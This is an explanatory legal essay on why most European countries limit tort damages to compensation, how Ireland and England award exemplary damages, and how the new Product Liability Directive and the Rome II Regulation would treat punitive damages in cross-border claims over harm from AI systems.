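# Punitive damages in European tort law and the deterrence of low-probability AI catastrophes

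## What are punitive damages, and where do they exist in Europe?

Punitive damages are money that a court in a civil case orders a wrongdoer to pay on top of compensation, to punish the wrongdoer or to deter others. English lawyers also call them exemplary damages. American courts have awarded them for more than two centuries. They do not exist in most of Europe, so an injured person there receives only compensation for their loss.

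This old difference now matters for artificial intelligence. Some American writers worry that an AI system could cause a catastrophe that costs far more than its developer, or the developer's insurers, could pay. A company that cannot pay for a disaster has less reason to spend money on preventing it. These writers therefore want courts to add punitive damages when an AI system does modest harm that could easily have been much worse. Most European courts have no power to do so. It is harder to say whether this makes Europe less safe, because European states control dangerous industries mostly by other means.

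### Tort law and the measure of damages

Tort law determines when a person must pay for harming someone else, where the duty to pay comes from the law rather than a contract. Continental lawyers call this delict or non-contractual liability. The injured person brings the claim and normally keeps the money, whereas in a criminal case the state usually prosecutes and collects any fine.

Liability can depend on fault or be strict. In a fault-based claim, the claimant must prove that the defendant acted intentionally or carelessly and that this caused the claimant's damage. Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains that for a defective product, the claimant need only show a defect, some damage and a causal link between them. Someone cut by an exploding bottle does not have to find out what went wrong at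 the bottling plant. Strict liability affects whether the defendant has to pay, but it does not raise the amount.

Compensatory damages compensate only for the claimant's loss. They cover financial losses and, to an extent that varies by country, pain and suffering. Suppose a warehouse robot crushes a visitor's hand. Her treatment costs $20,000, she loses $10,000 in wages, and the court values her pain at $30,000. Her compensatory damages are $60,000, and in nearly all of Europe that is the whole award. If the manufacturer knew that the robot's emergency stop often failed and sold it anyway, an American jury might add $180,000 in punitive damages. The manufacturer would pay $240,000 in total, four times the loss it caused.

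### When American courts award them

The rules differ between US states, and a few allow punitive damages only where a statute provides for them, or not at all. The claimant typically has to show malice, fraud or a conscious disregard of other people's safety, since carelessness alone is usually not enough. Many states require stronger evidence of this than the ordinary civil standard. A jury often decides both whether to punish and how much to award, though judges can reduce the sum and the US Constitution limits its size.

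At a conference of private-law scholars in Augsburg, Catherine Sharkey of New York University observed that American courts award punitive damages much more often against companies that failed to keep up with safety standards than against individuals who acted out of malice (summarised in Okur, 2024, *Who's Afraid of Punitive Damages?*). She argued that retribution makes little sense against a corporation and that deterrence has become a more prominent aim. By this account, an AI developer that cut corners on safety would be a fairly ordinary defendant.

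Most of the money goes to the claimant. In the conclusion to *Punitive Damages in Private International Law*, Vanleenhove (2017) describes punitive damages as a reward that encourages private people to sue, in a country that relies on private lawsuits to keep the public safe. He writes that European governments pursue the same goal through regulation, state supervision and social security.

Plaintiffs do not always keep the whole punitive award, however. Sharkey reported that many states have "split recovery" statutes for product liability cases, which send between 50 and 75 per cent of a punitive award to the state or to a designated fund. At 75 per cent, the state would take $135,000 of the punitive award in the robot case, and the visitor would keep $105,000 in all. The manufacturer would still pay $240,000, so it would have the same reason to repair the emergency stop, but the visitor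 would have less reason to sue.

### England, Ireland and Cyprus

The main European exception is England, which is also where punitive damages began in their modern form. The leading case is *Rookes v Barnard* (1964). Douglas Rookes, a draughtsman at the airline BOAC, lost his job after he left his union and its officials threatened a strike. He sued the officials, and the House of Lords, then the highest court, used the case to restate the law on exemplary damages. Lord Devlin thought that punishment belonged in the criminal courts, but he did not think that judges could simply abolish an established remedy. He confined it to these situations:

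- government servants, such as police officers, act in an oppressive, arbitrary or unconstitutional way
- the defendant calculates that the wrong will bring in more than any compensation payable to the claimant
- a statute expressly authorises exemplary damages

The profit category comes closest to the worry about AI. A developer would seem to fit its wording if it knew of a dangerous defect, calculated that sales would exceed any likely compensation and released the system anyway. Mere carelessness would not be enough. Another obstacle is that most claims over an AI accident would be in negligence. Rachel Mulheron of Queen Mary University, whose paper Okur also summarises, said that English courts award exemplary damages for torts such as defamation and trespass to the person, but that they are not readily available for negligence or breaches of privacy. It remains uncertain what conduct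 would trigger them in those cases.

Parliament has narrowed the remedy further. Mulheron gave the Competition Act 1998 and the Law Reform (Miscellaneous Provisions) Act 1934 as examples. Under the 1934 act, a dead person's estate can bring the claim the victim would have had but cannot recover exemplary damages, which limits their use against conduct that risks killing people.

The line between compensation and punishment is also less clear in practice than in the definitions. Mulheron contrasted two decisions on vindication, the public confirmation that the claimant was wronged. In *John v MGN* (1997), a defamation case, the Court of Appeal counted vindication as a purpose of compensatory damages. In *A v Bottrill* (2002), the Privy Council, a London court that then heard final appeals from New Zealand, treated it as a function of punitive damages.

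Scotland, which has its own private law, does not award punitive damages. Since the United Kingdom left the European Union, the exceptions inside the Union are Ireland and Cyprus, two smaller states with a common-law inheritance. Irish courts award exemplary damages and have applied Lord Devlin's categories less strictly than English courts. In *Conway v Irish National Teachers' Organisation* (1991), the Irish Supreme Court upheld such an award against a union whose industrial action had kept a child out of primary school, in breach of her constitutional right to education. Cyprus, a former British colony whose law of civil wrongs is modelled on English common law, also recognises exemplary damages.

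### Foreign law, foreign judgments and public policy

Courts in a country that does not award punitive damages in domestic cases may still encounter them in two ways when a case has a foreign element.

A French tourist injured in California through the fault of an AI company with offices in France and the United States might sue in France. The French court then has to decide which country's law governs the claim (the "applicable law"). If it is Californian law, the French judge has to work out what a Californian court would award her, and would be the one to order any punitive damages.

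Alternatively, she sues in California and wins, but the company's remaining assets are in France, so she asks a French court to recognise and enforce the American judgment. The French court does not retry the case, because *révision au fond* (review of the merits) is prohibited. It decides only whether French officials will help collect the punitive damages she has already been awarded.

In both situations the court can invoke the public policy exception, which lets it refuse a foreign rule or judgment that conflicts with fundamental principles of its own legal order. The exception is deliberately narrow. Vanleenhove explains that it protects only a country's most fundamental values, a smaller set than the rules the country treats as mandatory at home. Many international instruments also require the conflict to be "manifest". A French court therefore need not refuse punitive damages just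 because French law does not provide for them. It has to decide whether compensation without punishment is one of those fundamental values or just an ordinary feature of French law. European courts have given different answers, and Vanleenhove found that their openness also varies greatly between applying foreign law and enforcing foreign judgments.

### EU liability rules for AI in December 2026

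The European Union has no liability law specifically for AI. The European Commission proposed one, the AI Liability Directive, in September 2022. A directive obliges member states to pass national laws that achieve its aims. The proposal's first article, which EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)496* reproduces, covered only the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and the burden of proof in fault-based claims. In some cases, a court would have presumed that a developer's breach of a duty of care had caused the harmful output, unless the developer proved otherwise. National law would still have determined how damages were calculated.

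Even this proposal failed. The Commission listed it for withdrawal in February 2025 because it foresaw no agreement, and the formal notice followed on 6 October 2025, according to *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability*, a note from the European Association of Private International Law. The Commission left open whether it would try again. In *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*, Micallef Grimaud (2026) sees a broader shift from liability towards advance compliance under the AI Act, the EU regulation that imposes duties on AI companies according to the risk of their systems. Liability remains largely a matter of national law, including national laws that implement EU directives.

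The most important of those directives for AI is the new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), which replaces one from 1985. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), software counts as a product whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and the provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. Liability is strict. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect, and a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. The manufacturer also remains liable if a third party, such as a hacker, exploited the defect. The directive does not cover free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

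Claimants can now prove their case more easily. A claimant with a plausible case can obtain relevant evidence from the defendant, and if the defendant fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or a causal link, is likely. The drafters gave the inner workings of an AI system as an example of this complexity.

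The directive's limits matter more in a catastrophe. Only natural persons can claim under it, so a company or public authority that loses its computer systems to a rogue AI cannot. People can recover for death, physical or medically recognised psychological injury, damage to property that they do not use exclusively for work, and loss of data that they do not use professionally. They cannot claim for purely financial loss alone. A manufacturer also has a defence if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. This could be valuable to developers of systems that nobody fully understands, though states may depart from it under certain conditions, and Finland's draft law omits it.

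National law cannot cap the manufacturer's liability, but injured people can recover little from a manufacturer with no assets left. For insolvency, the European Parliament and Council provided only that member states may use existing compensation schemes or set up new ones, preferably without public money.

The new rules apply to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write them into national law. The 1985 directive still governs older products, so an AI model released in autumn 2026 stays under the old law unless an update or its own continued learning substantially modifies it.

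Many EU states were late in implementing the new Product Liability Directive. In the summer of 2026, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that three states had finished (Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia), while Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, updated August 2026) named the same three. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) records that Germany published its act on 27 October. At least four states have therefore finished, and probably more, since the Dutch and Slovak bills were already before parliament in the summer. The directive does not bind the United Kingdom, but its Law Commission opened a consultation on 8 October on treating software and AI systems as products. The government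 will not decide whether to legislate before the final report, due in late 2027.

Neither the abandoned proposal nor the Product Liability Directive provides for punitive damages. Most member states had none to preserve. The position is less clear in Ireland, which had not published a draft law to implement the directive by early December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). The directive gives injured people a right to "compensation" and forbids states to adopt stricter rules within its scope, which suggests that an Irish court could not add exemplary damages to a claim under it. But it leaves the calculation of compensation to national law and does not affect claims on other grounds, such as negligence. An Irish claimant could therefore also sue an AI developer in negligence and seek exemplary damages on that claim, but would have to prove fault.

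## Why do civil-law systems limit tort damages to compensation?

Continental tort law once included punishment. Roman law treated delict as a kind of private criminal law, and in the 19th century the German jurist Friedrich Carl von Savigny still thought that civil liability served partly as retribution. Wagner (2012), in *Punitive Damages*, traces the modern German rule to the drafters of the Civil Code, which took effect in 1900. Under the earlier law, damages depended on the defendant's blameworthiness as well as the claimant's loss. The drafters wanted to keep such moral reasoning out of the calculation, so they tied damages to the loss alone. Austria and Switzerland still take fault into account, although Austria does so only to reduce the award when the fault was slight.

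Limiting damages to compensation was therefore a choice, and European lawyers have given several reasons for it. Some object to any punishment in a civil court. Others object only to how American courts impose it, and a legislature could meet that objection by designing the remedy differently.

### Complaints about American practice

In *Punitive Damages* (2008), Helmut Koziol, a retired professor of the University of Vienna, opposes punitive damages. He finds it odd that jurors with no legal training decide complicated legal questions, and asks whether Americans having a heart attack would rather have a lawyer or a surgeon operate. He also complains that each side in an American case pays its own lawyer even if it wins. Claimants with spurious cases can therefore extract money from businesses just by threatening to sue.

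*The Punitive Damages Debate in Continental Europe* (Meurkens, 2024) describes fear of a "compensation culture" as a common European reason for rejecting punitive damages. That fear comes from cases like *BMW v Gore*, in which BMW had repainted Dr Gore's new car after it was scratched in transit. An Alabama jury awarded him $4,000 for the car's lower value and $4 million in punitive damages, which it calculated by multiplying his loss by the roughly 1,000 repainted cars that BMW had sold. The Alabama Supreme Court halved the punitive award, the US Supreme Court found even $2 million disproportionate, and Gore ended up with $50,000.

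American courts have since become stricter. In *State Farm v Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court suggested that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. A European legislature could go further by leaving juries out and setting a fixed maximum. Vanleenhove and De Bruyne argue in *Redefining the Public Policy Exception in the Context of Punitive Damages* (2018) that European courts should refuse to enforce foreign punitive awards only when the amount is excessive. That is a sensible answer to complaints about *Gore*, but it does not help if punitive damages are wrong in any amount.

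### Full compensation as a ceiling

Section 249 of the German Civil Code requires a person who owes damages to restore the position that would exist if the harmful event had not happened. For financial loss, a German court compares the claimant's actual position with the one she would have been in and awards the difference. The court assesses compensation for pain separately, but this too depends on what she suffered. In the robot case from the previous section, the visitor with the crushed hand was $60,000 worse off, including the amount the court assigned to her pain. This sum is the same whether or not the manufacturer knew about the faulty emergency stop, so a German court has no basis for awarding the additional $180,000 that an American jury might.

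French law also limits tort damages to compensation, but with less statutory text. Article 1240 of the Civil Code obliges anyone whose fault causes damage to repair it. The courts have developed from this the principle of *réparation intégrale* (full compensation), which lawyers summarise as *tout le dommage, mais rien que le dommage* (all of the damage, but nothing except the damage).

Article 10:101 of the European Group on Tort Law's *Principles of European Tort Law* similarly describes damages as a payment that restores the victim, as far as money can, to the position she would have been in without the wrong. The *Principles* are a proposal by legal scholars for a future system, meant partly to guide national legislatures, and they bind no court.

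In its strongest form, the objection to punitive damages is that tort law exists to decide who bears a loss someone has suffered. Once the defendant has paid for the whole loss, the court has nothing left to decide.

However, this mostly restates the rule. Section 249 sets out how to calculate compensation, but it does not show that a legislature may never add another remedy. François-Xavier Licari of the University of Metz similarly argues that French case law has never counted full compensation among the principles that the public policy exception protects (reproduced in Requejo 2010, *Licari on Punitive Damages*). If he is right, full compensation is an ordinary rule of French law, and an ordinary statute could depart from it.

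The objection may persuade continental lawyers more than others because of how they learn law. *A Common Lawyer's Perspective on the European Perspective on Punitive Damages* attributes the disagreement mainly to history. Under the influence of Roman law and the French Revolution, civil lawyers learned to treat law as a system of general principles and to resist anomalies. The common law grew one case at a time, and its judges worried less about whether punishment fitted the rest of tort law. This history explains the disagreement, but it does not show that civil lawyers are wrong to value consistency.

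### The claimant's windfall

The best argument for limiting damages to compensation comes from the Austrian jurist Franz Bydlinski, whose reasoning Koziol adopts. Any rule of private law that benefits one person burdens another, so there must be a reason why one should pay and a reason why the other should receive the money from that person in particular. Under this requirement, which Bydlinski calls mutual justification, a reason that concerns only one of the two parties is not enough, however strong it is.

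Punitive damages fail this test. The manufacturer's indifference to a dangerous defect is a good reason to take $180,000 from it, but not to give the money to the visitor, whose loss it has already compensated, instead of to a hospital or to the people whom the same robot might injure next year. Koziol applies the same reasoning to deterrence, which justifies making the manufacturer pay but not giving the money to the visitor. He observes that nobody has proposed giving crime victims a share of criminal fines, even though many crimes also wrong a particular person.

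Some American scholars have tried to justify giving punitive damages to the claimant by identifying a further injury she has suffered. Anthony Sebok argues that someone who deliberately disregards another person's rights also violates that person's right to be treated as someone whose rights deserve respect. Richard Wright similarly describes an injury to dignity that ordinary damages leave out. Koziol finds this approach more helpful than the other theories, but he thinks an award for an insult is compensation, so its size has to fit what courts award for other kinds of emotional harm. It would also be limited to intentional wrongs, since a careless person does not insult anyone.

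A simpler solution is to pay the money to someone other than the victim. Koziol accepts that if private law has to be used for deterrence, the payment should go to a fund with a public or social purpose. As a fallback, he suggests that associations could sue for the punitive sum and pass it on to public authorities or social institutions, perhaps keeping a lump sum for preparing the claim.

The lump sum matters because claimants have less reason to seek punitive damages when the money goes elsewhere, as much of it does under the American split-recovery statutes. This is a bigger problem in the United States, where a successful claimant may owe her lawyer up to 40 per cent of what she wins and a punitive award helps to cover the fee. In continental Europe the loser generally pays the winner's legal costs, so the visitor could still afford to sue for her $60,000 and leave the punitive claim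 to an association. Koziol worries that this would duplicate a good deal of work, because the visitor's claim, the association's claim and sometimes a criminal trial would all concern the same robot.

The windfall objection therefore applies only to letting the claimant keep money beyond the loss, and paying the excess to a public fund would avoid it. But such a payment is a civil penalty, which looks much more like a fine than damages do, so it is harder to explain why a civil court should impose it. Vanleenhove and De Bruyne describe this problem in France, where certain statutes let civil courts impose fines payable to the state. Such fines leave the principle of strict compensation intact, but critics object that they punish the defendant without the protections of criminal law.

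### Punishment without criminal safeguards

*The Power of Punitive Damages* (Meurkens and Nordin 2012) summarises the traditional continental view that only the government may punish. Koziol regards the separation of criminal law from private law as an achievement of modern legal culture, and mixing them as a relapse into archaic practice. The separation matters in practice because it protects defendants.

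Under Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, anyone facing a criminal charge is presumed innocent. The prosecution has to prove guilt to a high standard, and European and national rules restrict second trials for the same offence. Civil defendants have weaker protections because somebody has to bear the loss whichever way the case goes. Koziol points out that civil courts may accept *prima facie* proof, inferring fault or causation from the way such accidents typically happen. Some legal systems also measure civil fault objectively, by what a reasonable person would have done, even if the defendant could not have done better.

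The difference is larger in some countries than in others. An English civil court needs only to find that a fact is more likely true than not, whereas a German one must be convinced of it. But the new Product Liability Directive allows every court in the EU to presume a defect when the manufacturer fails to disclose evidence. This presumption is a reasonable way to get an injured person compensated, but it would be a poor basis for punishment.

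Repeated punishment is harder to prevent. Suppose the faulty emergency stop injures ten visitors, and ten juries each award $180,000 to punish the manufacturer for its conduct as a whole. The manufacturer pays $1.8 million for conduct that each jury thought deserved a tenth of that. If only the first visitor to sue receives punitive damages, people with worse injuries who took longer to recover get nothing extra. The English Court of Appeal faced this problem in *AB v South West Water Services* (1993), in which about 180 people sued over contaminated drinking water. One judge asked how a court could fix and divide the punitive sum unless it quantified all the claims at once. The court refused punitive damages partly because there were so many claimants.

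In *Philip Morris v Williams* (2007), the US Supreme Court held that a jury may consider harm to other people when it judges how reprehensible the conduct was, but may punish the defendant only for the harm to the claimant. This rule avoids punishing the same harm twice. Koziol replies that it punishes too little when the other victims never sue.

A legislature could answer much of this objection by adding the safeguards to punitive damages. It could require the criminal standard of proof, exclude presumptions from the punitive part of the case, hear all the claims together and deduct any fine the defendant has already paid. The proceedings would be slower and more expensive, and at some point a criminal trial would be easier.

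A large civil penalty might require criminal safeguards whatever the statute calls it. Since *Engel v Netherlands* (1976), the European Court of Human Rights has decided what counts as a criminal charge by looking at the nature of the offence and the severity of the penalty, as well as the label in national law. It has treated a deterrent and punitive purpose as a sign that a sanction is criminal.

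### Penalties that no statute defines

The next objection rests on the criminal-law principle of *nulla poena sine lege*, or no penalty without a law. Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights and Article 103 of the German constitution both contain this principle. People should be able to find out in advance which conduct is punishable and how severe the punishment could be.

Traditional punitive damages give people little guidance on which conduct will be punished or how severely. A court can award them for conduct that it considers malicious, oppressive or high-handed, and no table of penalties exists. In a 1997 report that Koziol quotes, the English Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, argued that legislators had a moral duty to make clear what conduct leads to sanctions, and that broad judicial discretion to award exemplary damages ignored this duty.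 The American scholar Dan Dobbs had said more bluntly that nobody can measure punitive damages, so nothing effectively limits them.

Legal systems differ in what the principle of legality requires. The European Court of Human Rights accepts judge-made criminal law if a person could reasonably have foreseen how the courts would apply it, but the German constitution requires a written law. An English judge could therefore develop a new category of punishment in ways that a German judge could not.

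Still, this objection is the easiest to meet, because a parliament can pass the required statute. The statute need not list every forbidden act. In 2011 the French Constitutional Council upheld a provision that let courts fine businesses for imposing a "significant imbalance" on their trading partners. That phrase is vague, but the provision set a maximum fine of €2 million. Koziol is also less worried when the amount is fixed. He concludes that charging people who infringe intellectual property rights twice the normal licence fee is unlikely to get out of control, because the increase is strictly defined. A penalty that a judge calculated in each case, with no upper limit, would be much more vulnerable to the objection.

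### Deterrence by the state

The last objection is that Europe does not need punitive damages, because the state already performs the role that Vanleenhove's *Conclusion* assigns to private lawsuits in America. Carrington (2004) adds that American courts were designed partly to let private people enforce what other countries treat as public law.

Koziol adds some reasons why Europeans may feel less need for punitive damages. He suspects that criminal punishment, and especially administrative fines, matter more in Europe. Several countries have begun to punish companies as well as individuals. The law of unjust enrichment can take away profits from a wrong even if the defendant was not at fault, although Koziol admits that it usually misses indirect gains.

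He also argues that damages have a weakness as a way to prevent harm, because a claimant cannot sue for them until she has suffered some damage. If the aim is prevention, the law should respond to the dangerous conduct whether or not anyone has been hurt. A regulator with adequate powers can do this by inspecting the robot factory and ordering the company to repair the emergency stop. For harms that would be very large and come with little warning, this seems to me the most serious practical argument against relying on tort.

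Unlike the others, this objection depends on facts, because it holds only as far as regulators and prosecutors actually deter the conduct. Koziol concedes that criminal law sometimes protects people too weakly, and that more prosecutions could overload the criminal courts. He would respond by improving criminal and administrative law and by letting private people prosecute. That may be the better system, but until a country adopts it, a wrongdoer there can escape both the regulator and the civil courts. Where regulators already impose heavy fines, punitive damages would add little and risk punishing the same conduct twice.

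### Prevention as an aim of tort law

Compensatory damages deter to some extent. A manufacturer that expects to pay $60,000 for every crushed hand has a reason to spend money on emergency stops. European lawyers disagree about whether deterrence is a welcome side effect or an aim that could justify awarding more than the loss.

Wagner argues for taking prevention seriously and separates deterrence, which looks ahead to future conduct, from retribution, which punishes past conduct. He thinks that much of the European criticism of punitive damages is aimed at retribution, and he suggests the name "preventive damages" for awards that only deter. This distinction answers the complaint that tort law should not express moral outrage, but it does not answer Bydlinski's objection, because the need to deter a manufacturer is still no reason to pay the visitor.

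Article 10:101 of the Principles of European Tort Law says that damages "also serve the aim of preventing harm". According to Koziol, the drafters meant to exclude punitive damages altogether, because these always seemed out of proportion to the victim's loss. Wagner finds the text ambiguous about whether prevention could ever justify a larger award. The Draft Common Frame of Reference, another scholarly model for European private law, does not mention deterrence as a function of damages. Its definition of reparation suggests that victims should not end up better off than they would have been without the damage.

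In *The Principles of European Tort Law*, the law-and-economics scholars Van den Bergh and Visscher doubted that the Principles pursued prevention very far. They objected that the rules limit damages to normal losses, so an injurer need not pay for abnormally high ones, and that strict liability covers only abnormally dangerous activities. But they did not think every country had to put deterrence first. Full compensation can give potential victims less reason to be careful, so compensation and deterrence sometimes conflict, and countries may reasonably rank them differently.

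EU law gives the best support to those who defend prevention as an aim of tort damages. In *Von Colson* (1984), two women were refused jobs at a German prison because of their sex, and German law entitled them to little more than the cost of applying. The European Court of Justice held that this was not enough, because a country that chose compensation as its sanction for discrimination had to set an amount with a real deterrent effect. Wagner observes that in later competition cases the court stressed deterrence in *Courage* (2001) and compensation in *Manfredi* (2006). When he wrote in 2012, the court had not decided whether the need to enforce EU law could justify paying claimants more than they had lost. Two years later, Directive 2014/104 settled the question for competition law. It entitles victims of cartels to full compensation and forbids overcompensation, including through punitive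 or multiple damages.

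## When does the Rome II Regulation let foreign punitive damages in?

The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 864/2007 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2007), which lawyers call Rome II, decides which country's law governs a tort claim connected to more than one country. It matters only when a European court hears the claim itself, not when the court is asked to enforce a foreign judgment. A court hearing the claim can award punitive damages under foreign law only if Rome II makes that law applicable and the court's own public policy allows the award.

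Rome II binds the courts of every EU country except Denmark, and the United Kingdom has kept a version of it. It excludes some claims, including those for defamation and nuclear damage. Judges must apply the law it designates, even if that law is from outside the EU. Each US state counts as a separate country for this purpose. Punitive damages are therefore possible after an accident in California but not after one in Nebraska, where courts treat them as unconstitutional.

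### Finding the applicable law

Under the general rule in Article 4, the law of the country where the damage occurs governs the claim, even if the defendant acted elsewhere. For a personal injury, this means the country where the victim was hurt. If the victim and the defendant both live in the same country, that country's law applies instead. A company is treated as living where it has its central administration or, if the harm arises from a branch's work, where that branch is located. A court can also apply the law of another country that has a manifestly closer connection with the case, for example because the parties already had a contract there.

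Article 5 has a separate rule for defective products. The judge applies the law of the first country on this list where the product was marketed: the country where the victim lives, the country where the buyer acquired the product, and the country where the damage occurred. If the defendant could not reasonably have foreseen that marketing, the law of the defendant's own country applies instead.

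The product rule exists because the place of an accident can be a matter of chance. The European Commission's *Amended proposal for a European Parliament and Council Regulation* (2006) gave the example of a German tourist who takes a Dutch-made hairdryer to Thailand. Thai law would have little to do with a dispute between the tourist and the manufacturer.

Rome II does not define "product". Since the new Product Liability Directive covers software, courts will probably treat an AI model as a product under Rome II. But the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) reports another disagreement, about whether the defendant must have marketed the exact product that caused the harm or only one of the same type. This could matter if a developer releases different versions of a model in Europe and America.

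Article 14 lets the parties choose the applicable law after the harm has happened. They can agree earlier only if all of them are acting commercially and negotiate the agreement freely, so a consumer who accepts an AI company's standard terms does not choose the law for a later tort claim. According to the European Commission, parties have rarely used this freedom, although in some countries they can do so by not mentioning foreign law in court. A defendant facing punitive damages would have no reason to agree to the law that provides for them.

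### The remedy comes with the law

Under Article 15(c), the applicable law governs "the existence, the nature and the assessment of damage or the remedy claimed". A judge who applies Californian law to decide whether a developer is liable must therefore also use it to decide what the developer owes, including any punitive damages.

The European Parliament proposed instead that courts should generally assess damages under their own law, except in traffic cases. The Commission rejected this, arguing that the assessment of damages was vital to victims and that the law governing the claim better reflected what both sides could expect. Under Parliament's rule, a German court would have assessed damages under German law even for an accident in California, and foreign punitive damages would hardly ever have come up.

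Article 15(c) can also leave claimants with less than they would get at home. In *Scales v Motor Insurers' Bureau* (2020), an English judge applied Spain's fixed rules on damages while conceding that they undercompensated the claimant.

Article 16 allows a court to apply its own country's overriding mandatory rules whatever law governs the claim. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2003)427* (2003) describes these as rules that a state considers crucial to its political, social or economic order. A court applies them without first looking at what the foreign law provides. The Court of Justice interprets the category narrowly. In a 2024 case against the insurer HUK-Coburg, it held that a national rule on compensating bereaved relatives could qualify only if it protected an essential public interest that the foreign law could not. A court would probably struggle to show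 this for the ordinary rule that damages only compensate.

The Commission had also proposed letting courts give effect to the overriding rules of other countries, but the Council, which represents the member states' governments, deleted that provision. A claimant whose case falls under German law therefore cannot use Article 16 to bring in Californian punitive damages.

### Public policy and "excessive" damages

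Public policy is the last ground on which a court can refuse to apply foreign law that awards punitive damages. Article 26 allows this only if applying the foreign law would be "manifestly incompatible" with the public policy of the court's own country. Recital 32 adds that a court may regard non-compensatory damages "of an excessive nature" as contrary to its public policy, depending on the circumstances of the case and the court's own legal order. A recital helps courts interpret a regulation but does not bind them.

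The Commission's first proposal was much stricter. Many contributors to its consultation had objected to European courts applying non-EU laws that awarded more than compensation. They suggested a specific rule like Article 40(3) of Germany's Introductory Act to the Civil Code, which blocks foreign claims that go substantially beyond adequate compensation or plainly serve another purpose. Article 24 of the 2003 proposal therefore made all non-compensatory damages contrary to "Community public policy", a standard for the whole EU, so national courts would have had to refuse punitive damages whatever the amount.

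The proposal was awkward for countries that awarded exemplary damages themselves. Article 24 covered any law that the regulation designated, so a German court hearing a case about an accident in London would have had to treat English exemplary damages as contrary to Community public policy. According to Blackwell's synopsis of its report, a UK parliamentary committee thought the regulation should not try to harmonise national laws on non-compensatory damages.

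In July 2005, Parliament proposed moving the rule into the article on each country's own public policy and limiting it to excessive amounts. The European Commission agreed, provided the text made clear that punitive damages "are not ipso facto excessive". The governments in the Council could not agree on the wording. According to the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission to the European Parliament* (2006), the Council had already rejected a special article, and the idea was then moved to a recital before being dropped. Nobody disputed that the general public policy clause gave enough protection against extreme awards.

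Parliament then brought the idea back at second reading. Its amendment allowed courts to treat non-compensatory damages as contrary to their own public policy (summarised in the European Parliament's *Judicial cooperation in civil and commercial matters*). The Commission accepted this but preferred wording that made it clearer that such damages were not in themselves contrary to public policy. Parliament and the Council negotiated a joint version in June 2007, and the final text has a recital that mentions only excessive damages.

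The recital's word "excessive" reflects the Commission's view that punitive damages can be acceptable in some amount, and its reference to the court's own legal order reflects the governments' failure to agree on a common rule. That reference also fits the usual division of work in EU law, since the Court of Justice held in 2000 that it does not define a country's public policy but does review the limits within which national courts may rely on that policy.

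The drafters set no maximum ratio between punitive and compensatory damages, and they did not say whether a court that finds an award excessive should refuse all of it or only the excess. By January 2025, the Court of Justice had given 11 judgments on Rome II, none about Article 26, so national courts still have wide discretion. An Irish judge could hardly object to exemplary damages in principle, because Irish courts award them. A German judge could point to Article 40(3), which still applies to claims outside Rome II, such as defamation. But that provision blocks even moderate damages if their purpose is punitive, so it is an uncertain guide to a recital that mentions only excessive damages.

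### A Californian model injures someone in Germany

Suppose a San Francisco company develops the AI model that controls the warehouse robot with the faulty emergency stop. The company sells the model in Germany, where the robot crushes the hand of a visitor to a Hamburg warehouse. She lives in Germany and sues there.

German law applies under Article 5, because she lives in Germany and the company marketed the model there. If the court decided the model was not a product, German law would still apply under Article 4, because the injury happened in Hamburg. Under Article 15(c), German law also determines the remedy, so she receives only her $60,000 in compensation. The court may take account of Californian safety rules when it assesses the company's conduct, but those rules do not change the remedy.

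No Californian rule applies, so the German judge never has to decide whether to refuse punitive damages as contrary to public policy.

Californian law could apply in a few less common situations. If the visitor lived in California and was only passing through Hamburg, she and the company would have the same home state, and Californian law would normally apply. The foreseeability rule could also replace German law with Californian law if the model reached Germany through a reseller that the company could not have anticipated. The rule is meant to protect the company, but here it would expose the company to punitive damages, so the company would be better off not relying on it.

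The most important exception for a large accident is Article 7, on environmental damage. If the company's model controlled a German chemical plant and released poison into the Rhine, people harmed by the pollution could choose between the law of the country where the damage occurred and the law of the country where the event that caused it took place. They could argue that this event was the decision in San Francisco to release an unsafe model, while the company would argue that it happened at the plant in Germany. The European Commission lists the place of the decision that causes environmental damage among the remaining uncertainties. If the victims won this argument, the German court would apply Californian law and have to consider Article 26.

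### A French model injures someone in California

Now suppose the developer is based in Paris and sells its model in California, where the robot injures a Los Angeles resident who is visiting a warehouse in the city. She would probably sue there, but she might choose a French court because the company's assets are in France.

Article 5 now makes Californian law applicable, and Article 15(c) extends it to remedies. The French judge would have to apply those remedies without a jury, because French law still governs procedure.

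Proving the content of foreign law may be difficult. The European Commission reports that 49 per cent of the stakeholders consulted for a 2021 study of Rome II noted problems in establishing it. In Spain and Malta, the party relying on foreign law has to prove it, and if they fail, the court applies its own law. If the developer were Spanish and the visitor failed to prove Californian law, she would lose the punitive damages before anyone raised a public policy objection.

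If the French judge concludes that a Californian court would award $180,000 in punitive damages, the judge must next decide whether that amount is excessive. It is three times the claimant's compensation, whereas the jury in *Gore* awarded a thousand times the compensation. A judge who follows recital 32 has a good reason to allow it, and the company would then pay $240,000 in total. If the judge refuses it, the claimant receives $60,000, or more if French public policy permits a reduced punitive award. A judge could much more easily refuse a punitive award of $6 million for the same injury.

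The company could avoid this question by showing that it could not reasonably have foreseen the sale of its model, or of a similar one, in California. French law would then apply, and she would receive only compensation. A developer that offers its models worldwide would find that defence hard to sustain.

### The Commission's review in January 2025

The European Commission's *On the application of Regulation (EC) No 864/2007* (2025) was the first general assessment of Rome II since it took effect in 2009. It found that the regulation generally works well. Most of the member states that responded had little practical experience of choice-of-law problems involving AI, and some thought it premature to solve problems that had not yet appeared. Another question was whether AI needed special rules, since Rome II is deliberately technology neutral. Legal systems had also not settled whether the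 producer or user of an AI system should be primarily liable. The Commission concluded that the time "may not yet be ripe" for AI-specific changes.

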